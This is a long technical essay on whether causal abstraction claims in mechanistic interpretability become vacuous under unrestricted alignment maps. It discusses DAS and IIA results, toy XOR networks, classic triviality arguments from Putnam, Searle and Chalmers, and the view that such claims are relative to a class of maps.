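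Sutter and colleagues found that even a linear map sometimes has a higher IIA than the model's accuracy, and suggest that it too may "learn the task". *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) reports a related result, that swapping a trained part of the activations often changes a model's output more than swapping all of them. In one example, the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B reads a movie review and has to continue with "terrible" or "great". Replacing the entire activation pattern just before the output with the one from another review shifts the answer exactly as much as switching the reviews. Swapping only a single direction trained with DAS shifts the answer three times as far.

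One direction can shift the answer more than the whole pattern does because the effects of separate directions approximately add up. If one direction shifts the answer by three units and the whole pattern shifts it by one, the remaining directions must shift it back by about two. The usual training objective for DAS rewards larger shifts, so it favors directions whose effect the rest of the pattern normally cancels. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of switching the inputs instead, most of the excess disappeared. This suggests that the training objective still shapes the result when maps are restricted to rotations. But they measured the size of the shift and not IIA, which only records which answer scores highest, so their result doesn't show that published IIA scores are too high.

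Some evidence on linear maps is more reassuring. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tests whether successful swaps work only by pushing the later layers outside their normal range of activity. In trained models that the experimenters had not altered, this was true of at most 0.8% of successful swaps, whether the swaps used DAS or simpler methods. The two findings are compatible, since a swap can have an exaggerated effect while every later layer stays within its normal range.

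### When training fails to find a map

Despite the results on random networks, even a very flexible map can't always be trained to fit. In the fully trained equality network, IIA for "identity of first argument" stayed near 50% with every kind of map, including a RevNet with ten layers.

The low score could mean that the map fitted its training swaps but failed on new ones, or that it never fitted the training swaps. Sutter and colleagues found that the score on the training data never rose above 55%, so poor generalization was not the only problem. When they repeated the experiment with 1,000 training swaps instead of 1,280,000, the training score rose above 99%. This suggests that the map, a RevNet, was too small to fit the larger set. A map can reach 99% on its training swaps by memorizing them, so this score doesn't show that it would work on new ones.

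The network's activations help to explain why this algorithm is so hard to fit. A map has to recover which object came first, and the network has almost erased that information. Between the input and the third layer, the smallest distance between inputs that agree on both equalities shrank by a factor of about 250, compared with about 10 for inputs that disagree on at least one. The network therefore keeps inputs with different equalities well separated while moving the others close together. This may also be why maps had some success with this algorithm during the first half of the network's training, especially in the third layer, and lost it in the second half.

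So the failure does show that the network makes some information much harder to reach for a map of this size. The information is still there, and a larger RevNet might be able to use it. Whether training finds a good map depends on how much the map can represent, how many swaps it has to fit and how accessible the relevant details are in the activations.

Whether a fitting map is found also depends on how the map is trained. For the random model with 31 million parameters, the map's loss stopped improving between steps 4,000 and 6,000 and then dropped suddenly. An experimenter who had stopped at step 5,000 would have concluded that no map fits. For the two smallest models, training worked only with higher numerical precision and a larger learning rate. Sutter and colleagues found no good fit for a 410M model, which they attribute to poor training of the map, and say they lacked the computing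 power to tune it further.

Linear maps can also fail badly on real language models. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) trained a version of DAS to find the carry in addition, the 1 that moves to the next column when the digits add up to ten or more. The training used two post-trained versions of a language model and pairs of four-digit problems in which a different carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. On new problems, the swap produced the predicted answer only 1.6% of the time in one version and 12.5% in the other. Chance is far below 50% because the entire answer has to be right, but the scores were also under 10% on the problems used to choose the map. The low IIA could mean that the models don't store the carry in a form that a rotation can isolate, or that the search missed it.

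## What it means to call such a claim vacuous

Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction "becomes vacuous without assumptions about how models encode information". The problem doesn't arise, they say, if we allow only linear maps, for example, and they put the theorem under the heading "Unbounded Abstractions are Vacuous". So they are criticizing abstraction claims that allow unrestricted maps. But "vacuous" can mean several things, and the theorem supports some of these meanings much better than others.

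### Four charges

Someone who calls an abstraction claim vacuous might mean any of these:

- It is true of every system.
- It can't distinguish algorithms that give the same outputs.
- It carries no information about the network's interior.
- It is true but explains nothing.

The theorem shows that the claim is true of every network that solves the task and meets the other assumptions. Among large language models, that probably includes most of the networks anyone would want to study. The claim is still false of some other systems. The toy network computes XOR, so no map makes it implement an algorithm for AND. A network that keeps only the sum a + b doesn't implement copy-left under any map. The claim is false even of random networks with near-perfect IIA, because an abstraction claim also covers runs without interventions, and these networks get many of those wrong.

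The theorem fully establishes that the claim can't distinguish algorithms with the same outputs, as long as the assumptions hold. This is the most damaging of the four charges, because researchers adopted interventions to make such distinctions. If copy-left, copy-right and and-first are all true of the toy network, learning that and-first is true gives us no reason to reject the other two.

The charge about the interior is nearly right. If we already know that the assumptions hold, we learn nothing new from the existence of a map, because the theorem implies it. If we don't know whether they hold, we learn a little. For example, if copy-left fits a network for XOR, the layer that holds v must distinguish (0, 1) from (1, 0).

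We don't learn where the network keeps the variable in either case, because the proof works for any layer that has room and respects the algorithm's order. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes a related point about exact transformations, a looser relation than constructive abstraction. An exact transformation shows that two models agree under matching interventions, but not where the detailed model represents each variable of the simple one. Constructive abstraction also shows where, because it gives each variable its own group of neurons. With an unrestricted map, each variable still has its own coordinates, but a coordinate can depend on every neuron in the layer in any way.

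Whether the claim explains anything depends on what we expect of an explanation, so the theorem can't settle it. Even complete information about a network's interior may explain very little. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that every output has a "straightforward explanation", namely the full record of the computation that produced it. The record is a formal proof that this input gives this output, but it is usually too long to help anyone understand why.

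Geiger and colleagues give an example of a true claim that seems to explain the wrong thing. Their circuit solves hierarchical equality for two pairs of bits, using two internal variables:

- D1 is 1 if the first pair matches.
- D2 depends on all four bits at once, and is 1 if both pairs match or neither does.

D2 is the final answer and the output copies it, so D1 has no effect on the output. We now re-describe the circuit with two coordinates. The first is D1, and the second is 1 when D1 and D2 are equal, which happens exactly when the second pair matches. This map is invertible, and under it the circuit implements the algorithm that checks each pair separately and then compares the results.

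For example, suppose both pairs match in the base input, but only the second matches in the source input. The base has D1 = 1 and D2 = 1, so its new coordinates are (1, 1). Replacing the first coordinate with the source's gives (0, 1), which translates back to D1 = 0 and D2 = 0. The output changes from 1 to 0, as the algorithm predicts, but only because translating back through the map overwrites the finished answer.

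Many people would deny that this circuit really uses the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues think this intuition is about good explanation. They are inclined to accept that the circuit implements the algorithm, but add that a true implementation claim need not be "deeply explanatory". They also note that such claims look impeccable on an interventionist account, where explaining something means saying what would have happened otherwise and how one could control it. Concluding that an unrestricted claim explains nothing would require a stricter account of explanation, which the theorem doesn't provide.

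### Three forms of the claim

"The network implements this algorithm" can be short for three different claims:

- **Some map exists.** Among all invertible maps, at least one makes the network match the algorithm.
- **Some map in class C exists.** At least one map of a stated kind, such as a rotation, does so.
- **This particular map works.** The researcher names the map, and the network matches the algorithm under it.

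The theorem trivializes only "some map exists". "Some rotation exists" can be false, and for and-first on the toy network it is false.

How informative a claim about a class is depends on how wide the class is. On the task with three pairs of objects, ten-layer RevNets matched both formulas almost perfectly, but one-layer RevNets did not match both equally well. In tests by Sutter and colleagues on an ordinarily trained network, even very narrow one-layer RevNets fitted "(p and q) or (q and r)" almost perfectly, but none, however wide, reached a perfect score for "q and (p or r)" in the network's second layer. So a class of nonlinear maps can still fit one algorithm better than another, while a wider class can come close to triviality even though the theorem does not cover it.

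A single failed intervention can refute the claim that a particular map works. For example, one wrong output was enough to show that copy-left doesn't fit the toy network under a rotation of 45 degrees. The claim that some rotation works is still true, because smaller rotations do. To refute that kind of claim we have to rule out every map in the class, either by a proof or by a search that might miss one. (If the claim is only that a map reaches 90% IIA, one failure isn't enough, and we need a sample of swaps.)

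Experiments with distributed alignment search test one trained map, but researchers often report the result as "the network implements the algorithm". The inference is valid, because finding a map that works proves that one exists. But the reported claim doesn't specify which map was found, and there can be many that work. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the alignment between a given pair of models is not unique.

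The claim that some map exists is hard to refute for a reason that also arises in ordinary causal modeling. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates it with a dialogue. Sofia believes that A causes B, and predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar does something that sets B to 5 and finds that A is now always 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well, and asks him to try again. When he gets the result she predicted, she takes it as proof that she was right.

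Sofia counts an action as the intervention only if it has the effect her model predicts. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, by this standard, every causal model that fits the passive observations also passes every test by intervention, so no experiment can refute it. They also show how easy it is to adopt the standard by accident. They list four requirements that each look reasonable, such as "if it behaves like an intervention, it is that intervention", and show that any rule that meets all four is in effect Sofia's. Avoiding this standard requires giving up one of the requirements, so that an action can count as the intervention even if it doesn't have the predicted effect.

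Unrestricted maps leave the same loophole. If a swap gives the wrong output, we can always say we used the wrong map, and the theorem guarantees that another map gives the right output. We can't say this if we fix the map before the test.

### Is a working map a fact about the network?

A claim can be refutable and still tell us little about the network. The RevNets trained on random language models could have failed on new swaps but passed, even though the language models had learned nothing. "This map works" is always a claim about both a network and a map, and either can be responsible for the match.

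We built the toy network's map for the and-first algorithm by looking up the algorithm's answer to each of the 12 swaps in which the base and source differ, so the map contains and-first's entire pattern of answers.

With the identity map, v could only be h1, h2 or both together. If the outputs after the swaps were coin flips, the chance that at least one of these three options would match copy-left on all 12 swaps would be less than one in a thousand. The perfect match with copy-left must therefore come from the network.

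The map for and-first also could not have failed, because we built it from all 16 pairs and the toy network has no others to test it on. Only swaps that weren't used to build a map can test it, and even those may be too similar to the ones that were. For example, the RevNet for a random language model passed on new sentences with familiar names, but failed when the names were new too.

A map that is too simple to contain the algorithm can also mislead us. *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a LessWrong post, describes a model with two inputs. The output copies the first input through an intermediate variable, and the second input has no effect on the output. If we only consider the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), we can propose a simpler model, a chain in which one input sets an intermediate variable, which sets the output. We can then match the chain's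 input to the original model's second input.

This claim passes every test because the two inputs are always equal and interventions on the intermediate variable have the effects that the chain predicts. Yet the claim is wrong about which input is the cause. The error would show only on an input such as (1, 0), where the chain predicts 0 and the model outputs 1. One commenter suggested adding the condition that the inputs are equal. The post's author replied that this would make the predictions correct without making the chain a good account of the mechanism. One failed swap refutes a claim about a particular map, but a claim can pass every swap in a limited set and still describe the mechanism incorrectly.

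### What survives with unrestricted maps

Suppose we know only that an algorithm fits a network under some unrestricted map. We can still infer three things:

- **Correct outputs.** The network gives the algorithm's output on every ordinary input.
- **Sufficient size and order.** The network has at least one coordinate for each of the algorithm's variables, in layers that follow the algorithm's order.
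- **Preserved input information.** The layers that hold the variables keep apart any inputs that the algorithm needs to treat differently.

The network must also be able to produce every output that the algorithm gives after an intervention. This adds a constraint only when one of those outputs is never a right answer.

There is a strong case that this is too little for interpretability, because we can establish almost all of it without interchange interventions. We can run the network to check whether its outputs are correct, and we can read its size from its architecture. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the layers of nearly all transformers preserve the input. If the interventions add nothing to this, there was no reason to carry them out.

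The information a network preserves is also very weak evidence of how it works. A network could copy its input unchanged through ten layers and compute the answer in the last step. With an unrestricted map, and given the other assumptions, we could still place the variables of a complicated algorithm in those ten layers and get a perfect score, even though the layers only copy the input.

Researchers also hoped that interventions would solve a problem with probes, which can find information that the network never uses. Sutter and colleagues describe the hope that if changing a representation changes the behavior in a predictable way, we have found how the network "truly" encodes the feature. But with an unrestricted map, a predictable change may show only that whoever built the map found a state that produces the desired output.

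One reason to think that "vacuous" overstates the result is that researchers don't test truly unrestricted maps. Even the most flexible RevNets of Sutter and colleagues belong to a limited class, and on the trained equality network their score for "identity of first argument" stayed near chance on new swaps. This defense is only partly convincing, because the same kind of map fitted random language models perfectly, and limiting the class doesn't help much if the limit is too loose to exclude such fits.

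Geiger and colleagues offer a more positive reading of the theorem, as a recipe for control. For any suitable algorithm, it shows how to intervene on the network so that it behaves as the algorithm would, and how to change one variable while leaving the others as they were. They compare it to theorems, often presented as good news, showing that any agent that behaves in a certain way must have some corresponding internal structure.

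The control is real but easy to get. In the toy network, anyone who can overwrite the hidden layer and knows which states give which output has this control, with or without and-first. Geiger and colleagues themselves say that the theorems about internal structure put no limits on the mapping and don't show how the agent represents anything.

The best defense against the charge of vacuity is that the theorem is conditional and doesn't apply to claims about rotations. Sutter and colleagues don't advise giving up causal abstraction, but recommend deciding case by case which maps to allow. We can restrict ourselves to linear maps if we have reason to believe that a network encodes the relevant features linearly. Otherwise, we may have to balance the map's accuracy against its complexity, and they know of no principled way to do this.

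## Earlier triviality arguments about computation

Philosophers of mind ran into the problem of unrestricted maps decades before anyone applied causal abstraction to neural networks. They wanted to know what it takes for a physical object, such as a brain or a computer, to implement a computation. On the obvious account, an object implements a computation if its physical states can be paired with the computation's states so that changes in the object mirror steps in the computation. Triviality arguments aim to show that such a pairing exists for almost any object and any computation.

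The answer mattered greatly for functionalism, the view that having a mind means having the right internal organization, whatever the parts are made of. Many functionalists thought of this organization as a computation. If a rock implements the same computations as a brain, then either rocks have minds or this computational view is wrong. Shagrir mentions a version of the argument from the 1970s, in which Ian Hinckfuss suggested that a bucket of water in the sun could implement a person's functional organization if we classified the water's states suitably.

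### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Hilary Putnam gave the most precise version in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. His argument is about finite-state automata, abstract machines with a limited number of states and a table of which state follows which. Chalmers (1996) works through Putnam's example in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* The automaton alternates between two states, A and B, and the physical system can be a rock observed from 12:00 to 12:07.

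Putnam assumes that the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it. So we can divide the seven minutes into seven stages, s1 to s7, no two of which share a physical state. Let "a" mean that the rock is in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and "b" that it is in s2, s4 or s6. The rock then goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, just as the automaton goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. The method works for any automaton that runs without inputs, because we can work out its sequence of states and group the rock's stages to match.

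John Searle argued less formally that the wall behind him implements the WordStar word processor. *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* (Sprevak, 2012) retells the argument using Microsoft Word. A brick wall contains more than 10²⁵ atoms, all in motion, so some pattern in their activity almost certainly has the same structure as the electrical activity in a computer running Word. Searle concluded that whether something computes depends on the observer. He never produced the pattern, and Sprevak thinks a critic could fairly ask him to. Putnam's argument is stronger on this point because it includes a method for finding such a pattern.

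Putnam also considered automata with inputs and outputs. A rock can't implement a calculator, because it doesn't give the right answers. But Putnam argued that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton with that behavior, whatever happens inside. Functionalism would then collapse into behaviorism, the view that having a mind is just being disposed to behave in certain ways. The 2025 theorem supports much the same conclusion about networks.

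### Chalmers's demands

Chalmers replies that Putnam matched only a single run of the automaton. An implementation has to support counterfactuals: whenever the system is in a, it must go to b, however it got there. If the weather had been different at 12:01, the rock might have entered a state outside all seven stages, which Putnam's grouping doesn't cover. And if the automaton's table has C leading to D, the rock must have a counterpart of C that would have led to D's counterpart, even if the run never reached C.

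Chalmers then shows that a system can easily meet these demands if it has a clock, which reliably passes through a fixed sequence of states, and a dial, which stays wherever it is set. Sprevak notes that we could add both by putting a wristwatch inside the system. Suppose an automaton alternates between A and B if it starts in A, and between C and D if it starts in C. We pair the clock's successive states with A and B in alternation when the dial is at 1, and with C and D when it is at 2. Even if the dial stays at 1 forever, the system would have gone through C and D as required if the dial had been at 2. Every system with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton without inputs.

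Inputs make this harder because the automaton's next state can depend on them, while a clock runs the same way whatever the input. An input memory solves this problem. It is a part of the system that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, like a video camera that records everything. We can then pair each memory state with the state the automaton would have reached after that sequence. A dial again supplies the states that no sequence reaches.

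Suppose one machine outputs 0 whatever its input, and another computes whether its input is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If we add an input memory and a dial to the first machine, it also implements the second, a result that surprised even Chalmers.

Chalmers concludes that these automata are the wrong model, because their states have no parts. He replaces them with combinatorial-state automata, whose states are lists of components. Each component needs its own physical region and has a rule for its next value, which can depend on the other components. The system must follow these rules for every combination of component states. An ordinary input memory doesn't meet this requirement, because if each region records only the inputs and its own past, the first region's next state will be the same whatever the second region holds, even when the rule makes it depend on the second.

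| Demand | What it blocks | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Each change would also happen in other circumstances | Putnam's rock and, almost certainly, Searle's wall | A clock |
| The system has every transition in the automaton's table | A clock alone | A clock and a dial |
| The system would respond correctly to every input | A clock and a dial | An input memory and a dial, if the outputs are right |
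| Components have separate regions that work in every combination | An ordinary input memory | Regions that each copy the whole system at every step |

The last entry in the table is a loophole that Chalmers found in his own account. If every region records the full state of all the regions at each step, we can again choose the pairing freely. With three components, the records triple in length at every step and are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long after 100 steps, so no system we could meet does this. Chalmers still thinks such systems shouldn't count as implementing the computation. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but leaves the details open.

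Chalmers's account also allows one system to implement many automata, just as a computer can run several programs at once. Chalmers accepts this, but Shagrir finds it more troubling. If implementing the right automaton is enough for having a mind, then a system that implements several such automata might have several minds.

Some philosophers reject the appeal to counterfactuals. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends the weaker result that, over a limited time, every open system implements the trace of an automaton executing a program. A trace may be enough for a mind if only what actually happens can matter to it, but it isn't enough for interpretability, because interchange interventions test counterfactuals.

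### Separate regions

Sprevak thinks that Chalmers's account depends mainly on the demand for independent components, and that separate regions are the wrong way to define independence. Separate regions aren't necessary, because real devices can keep different values in the same place. A device can store them as signals of different frequencies that share the same space, as in AM radio. A mercury delay line, an early form of computer memory, stored them as pulses that traveled through the same mercury at different times.

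Sprevak also argues that separate regions aren't sufficient. We can pick out several adjacent regions of a rock. Each is an open system, so by Putnam's argument it implements any automaton we like. We then treat what happens at their borders as signals between the regions, and choose the pairing so that these signals match what a combinatorial-state automaton requires. The whole rock then seems to implement that automaton.

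This objection is less convincing than the one about shared regions. Putnam's method matches one run, but Chalmers requires the right result for every combination of component states. Sprevak says that counterfactual force isn't hard to add. But if we change one region of a rock and leave the others alone, the others have to respond correctly at the next step. In general, nothing makes them do so unless each region records the state of the rest, and then we have Chalmers's system again, which triples in size at every step.

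### Natural groupings and Newman's objection

Another response is to restrict which physical states we may group together. The four stages in Putnam's state a have only their odd numbers in common. Godfrey-Smith, in *Online Papers*, summarizes a 2009 article on arguments that a functional description either applies trivially to any complex system or only describes its behavior. Geiger and colleagues cite that article when discussing the possible remedy of accepting only natural groupings.

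It is hard to say what makes a grouping natural. Putnam's groupings are disjunctions (lists of alternatives joined by "or"), but so are many respectable ones. Sprevak points out that a rock can have the same total heat energy in countless different microscopic states, and that the states of an ordinary computer group together many different patterns of electrical signals. Chalmers doubts that any objective distinction between natural and unnatural states can support this restriction. The restriction is also hard to reconcile with functionalism, which was attractive partly because it made the physical details of the parts unimportant. Those details would matter again if implementation required the grouped states to be physically alike.

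The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general version of the problem in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that we know little about the physical world beyond its structure, meaning the pattern of relations among things. Newman objected that we can learn almost nothing from a purely structural claim except how many things there are.

Suppose someone claims that four things form a ring, with each thing related to the next. Four coins scattered in a drawer satisfy this claim, because we can number them from 1 to 4 and define a relation that holds from 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 to 1. In logic, any set of ordered pairs is a relation, so the claim is true of every collection of four things.

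The usual reply is that only some relations count. If "related" has to mean "touching", for example, the claim can be false of the coins. But this reply requires knowing which relation forms the pattern, and that is more than knowing the structure. Russell conceded Newman's point in a letter.

Causal abstraction already follows this reply in part, because it accepts only causal relations. We can't stipulate how a network's output depends on its activations, since the weights determine that. With unrestricted maps, however, we are almost as free in choosing the variables as Newman was in choosing the relation. The theorem shows that requiring causal relations is not enough if we can choose the variables they relate after the fact.

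Each of these responses has a drawback. Sprevak wants an account of implementation that is clear, blocks the triviality arguments and makes no reference to minds. He thinks it is easy to meet any two of these conditions but hard to meet all three. For example, if our own interests decide which groupings count, we can't explain minds in terms of computation without presupposing minds. Curtis-Trudel (2024) argues in *Computation in Context* that even if every system implements every computation, a claim about a particular computation can still be substantial relative to a way of regarding the system that the context makes salient.

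### How the 2025 theorem compares

Geiger and colleagues call Sutter and colleagues' theorem "an even stronger triviality argument". Putnam's and Searle's arguments used computations whose states had no parts, and they put very few constraints on the map. The theorem concerns algorithms with separate variables and covers interventions on each one. Geiger and colleagues think it applies to their own account of implementation and "plausibly" to all the earlier causal accounts.

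The theorem applies to fewer systems than Putnam's argument. His rock doesn't need to do anything in particular, but a network has to solve the task and meet the other assumptions. So the theorem is stronger only if its maps satisfy conditions that Putnam's grouping of states fails.

They meet the demand for counterfactuals, at least for the interventions that the theorem covers. A network's weights determine what follows from every activation pattern, including patterns that no input produces. In the toy network, the map for and-first gives the right output on all 12 swaps between different inputs, none of which occurs in ordinary use. The theorem covers only values that a variable takes on some input, whereas Chalmers asks for every transition in the table. This difference doesn't matter for and-first, because v takes both of its values on ordinary inputs.

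The maps also meet the demand on inputs and outputs, because they re-describe only the hidden layers.

Chalmers came close to the theorem in 1996, for computations without parts. A layer that gives different activations to different inputs serves as his input memory, and the activation patterns that no input produces serve as his dial. The theorem adds control over several variables, which we can change one at a time.

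The proof gets this control with much the same trick as Chalmers's tripling system. Every coordinate identifies the whole run it came from, just as each region of that system records all the others. Chalmers's system grows because its records get longer, but a network doesn't have to grow, because in theory each activation is a real number, which can hold unlimited information.

On an actual computer, the same growth appears in the numerical precision the construction needs. Suppose we apply it to a deeper network with two units in every layer, one variable in every layer and four possible inputs. Each coordinate in the first layer needs 4 different values, and swaps there produce 16 activation patterns. If these stay distinct, each coordinate in the second layer needs 16 values, and nested swaps produce 256 patterns. The number squares at every layer, so by the sixth layer each coordinate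 needs about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ values, far more than a 32-bit number can represent. This limit does little to prevent triviality in practice, because a single layer is enough to make rival algorithms fit, and Sutter and colleagues tested one layer at a time.

In Chalmers's automata, each component that the next step depends on must have its own region, and the maps fail this requirement. And-first outputs (a OR b) AND NOT v, where v is a AND b, so it needs one region for v and another for a OR b. Neither hidden unit alone determines v, so the constructed map makes v's coordinate depend on both units. The effect of changing v then varies with the base input. Taking v from the input (1, 1) adds 7 to the first unit and 1 to the second if the base is (0, 0), but adds 10 to the first and nothing to the second if the base is (0, 1).

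Chalmers anticipated this problem, warning that if an "arbitrary global mapping" can fix the value of each component, the requirement on parts has no effect, and his combinatorial automata become as easy to implement as simple ones. So the theorem doesn't refute his account as he wrote it, and Geiger and colleagues go too far in suggesting that it covers all the earlier causal accounts. In the toy network, for example, no choice of separate hidden units makes and-first fit.

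However, Chalmers's demand as written would rule out too much. In the small network with a 20-degree rotation, each of the algorithm's two variables is spread over both hidden units, so the network would fail the demand. The trained network in which distributed alignment search found the two equality relations would also fail, because the relations appeared only after a rotation. Similarly, in Sprevak's radio example, a receiver uses frequency to separate signals that share the same space. In digital form, this amounts to multiplying by an orthogonal matrix, which is a linear map in the sense used here. It would be odd to deny that the signals are separate just because they travel through the same place.

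Chalmers suspected that requiring separate regions was too strict, and suggested that a weaker kind of independence might be enough. Invertible maps provide one kind. Every combination of coordinate values corresponds to exactly one activation pattern, so we can always change one coordinate and keep the rest fixed. But this is true of both rotations and the map built for and-first, so it can't distinguish them. Sprevak would look for the difference in what the parts represent.

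When researchers can train the theorem's maps, the maps have another advantage over Putnam's grouping, because they can succeed on swaps that weren't in their training data. We group the rock's stages after watching the rock, so the grouping gives no prediction for 12:08. Geiger and colleagues write that even multi-layered reversible networks couldn't learn the necessary interventions, but this was true for "identity of first argument" and not for the two equality algorithms.

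## The view that every claim is relative to a class of maps

On one view, a causal abstraction claim is incomplete until it specifies a class of alignment maps. The full form of "this network implements this algorithm" is "network N implements algorithm A relative to class C". This is true when C contains at least one alignment map under which every interchange intervention on N gives the output that A predicts. Similarly, a statement about the structure of four coins scattered in a drawer is incomplete until we know which relations it allows. The coins form a ring if any relation counts, but perhaps not if only touching counts.

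The toy XOR network shows how much a claim depends on the class of maps. And-first stores a AND b, copy-left stores the first bit, and copy-right stores the second.

| Class of maps | Copy-left | Copy-right | And-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The identity alone | true | true | false |
| Linear maps | true | true | false |
| Only the map we built for and-first | false | false | true |
| All invertible maps | true | true | true |

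The third class contains only the map we made by looking up and-first's answers. Under that map, inserting v's value from (1, 0) into the base (0, 0) gives 0, but copy-left predicts 1. Copy-right fails in a similar way, and both still fail when v is assigned to other coordinates.

All twelve entries are facts about the same weights, and none contradicts another. Adding maps to a class can change an entry from "false" to "true", but never the reverse. So a fit is more informative when the class is narrow, and a failure to fit is more informative when the class is wide.

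### Definitions that leave room for the class

Geiger and colleagues, in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define implementation relative to a class of maps. They call an invertible re-description of a system a translation. An algorithm is an "abstraction-under-translation" of a system, relative to a class C of translations, if it is a constructive abstraction of the system under some translation in C. The system implements the algorithm if this holds for a "suitable" class.

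Sutter and colleagues similarly call an algorithm a V-abstraction of a network if the alignment map comes from a chosen family V, and a linear abstraction if V contains only linear maps.

The two definitions differ in what a map may change. Sutter and colleagues' maps re-describe each hidden layer separately and leave the inputs and outputs alone. Geiger and colleagues define a translation as any invertible function of all the variables together, although their own example leaves the inputs and outputs unchanged. Under their definition, we could replace the toy network's output y with a new output that is 1 when y differs from a OR b, and 0 otherwise. This translation is invertible because a, b and the new output determine y. On the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the new output is 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is a AND b. If such translations counted, a network that computes XOR would implement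 an algorithm for AND. So the theorem's "unrestricted" maps are still a restricted class, and without that restriction an abstraction claim wouldn't require the network's outputs to match the algorithm's.

The class also determines which operations on a system count as setting a variable. In Geiger and colleagues' circuit for comparing two pairs of bits, D1 records whether the first pair matches, and D2 is the final answer. Under their translation, setting "the first pair matches" to false means fixing D1 at 0 and also replacing D2's rule with one that gives 1 exactly when the second pair differs. Someone who rejects the translation can object that this intervenes on more than one variable.

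Choosing a class of maps also means choosing which differences between networks to ignore. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* points out that an abstraction of a model carries over to a re-described copy of that model, because translations can be composed. But the composed translation may fall outside the class. Suppose we rotate the toy network's hidden layer by 45 degrees and change the output rule to compensate. The outputs stay the same, and copy-left still fits under a linear map, because two rotations in a row make a rotation. Copy-left no longer fits if the identity is the only map allowed. The two networks are therefore equivalent for a researcher who allows all rotations, but not for one who allows only the identity.

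Some researchers fix the class in the definition. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* defines a network's representations using linear maps that never lengthen a vector. Others define features with a broad class of maps but search only a narrower one. *Arithmetic in the Wild* introduces features through invertible functions in general and mentions networks that store information as an angle or a magnitude, but it searches only orthogonal directions, so its results are relative to that narrower class.

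### The argument from the theorem

The case for relativity has three premises:

1. If all invertible maps count, every algorithm with the right outputs fits every network that solves the task and meets the theorem's other assumptions.
2. If only some maps count, some of those algorithms do not fit some of those networks.
3. The networks and algorithms are the same in both cases, and only the class differs.

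An abstraction claim can therefore rule out such an algorithm only if it restricts the maps, so anyone who uses the claim to say how a network works has to defend the restriction.

The theorem establishes the first premise. The second needs only one example, which the toy network provides. The network meets all of the theorem's assumptions, and copy-left and copy-right fit it under linear maps because the identity is linear.

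And-first doesn't fit. An earlier argument, based on reflections, ruled out nearly every rotation. The calculation below rules out all linear maps and shows why.

A linear map assigns v to the position along some axis through the hidden layer. Let the axis point in the direction (p, q), with p² + q² = 1. A swap moves the base along this axis until its position matches the source's. The perpendicular coordinate doesn't change.

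Take (0, 0) as the base. There a OR b is 0, so and-first outputs 0 whatever v is. Two of the swaps give these hidden layers:

- With v from (1, 0), the hidden layer is (p², pq).
- With v from (0, 1), the hidden layer is (pq, q²).

The product pq is never more than ½, so that unit never exceeds the network's threshold. For the output to be 0 in both cases, p² and q² must not exceed ½ either. Since they add up to 1, both equal ½, and the axis lies at 45 degrees. It can then run in either of two directions, and and-first fails in both:

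- **From (1, 0) to (0, 1).** The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same position along this axis, so they have the same value of v's coordinate. But v should be 0 for one and 1 for the other. With (0, 1) as the base, and-first requires a 1 when v comes from (0, 0) and a 0 when it comes from (1, 1). Both swaps give (½, ½).
- **From (0, 0) to (1, 1).** These two inputs now differ along the axis but have the same remaining coordinate. If v comes from (0, 0), the swap gives (0, 0) whichever of the two is the base. And-first requires a 0 for the base (0, 0) and a 1 for the base (1, 1).

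Giving both coordinates to v doesn't help, because and-first then gets only 11 of the 16 pairs right. Matrices that stretch or shear the hidden layer also fail, though the proof is longer.

Along the axis from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and-first gets 13 of the 16 pairs right, an IIA of about 81%. It fails only when v comes from (0, 0) and the base is a different input. The table's entry is "false" because the definition requires a perfect match, but a researcher who accepts an IIA of 80% would write "true".

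A fully explicit claim therefore needs more than three terms. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues define an approximate version that also depends on a measure of how similar two states are, a probability for each intervention, and a statistic that summarizes the results. The claim also depends on the set of inputs. A commenter on *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* shows that for any abstraction that holds on a finite set of inputs, we can construct another model that behaves the same way on those inputs but breaks the abstraction on a new one.

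Abstraction claims depend on the network as well as on the class of maps, and the three premises don't imply otherwise. A second network for XOR has hidden units that hold a AND b and a OR b, and it outputs 1 when the second unit is on and the first is off. Relative to linear maps, and-first fits this network perfectly, with v as the first unit. Copy-left and copy-right don't fit, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same hidden layer. All three verdicts are the opposite of those for the toy network. The class of maps is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the networks, though it appears only because the class is restricted.

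The restriction needs a defense when someone uses the result to make a claim about how the network works. A proof is enough to establish that no linear map makes and-first fit the toy network. Concluding that the toy network doesn't work by and-first also requires a reason to think that linear maps are the right ones to try.

### Usable information

Information theory has a well-developed example of a quantity that is relative to a class without being vacuous. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts with encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. By Claude Shannon's standard measure, the messages contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are nearly useless to everyone else.

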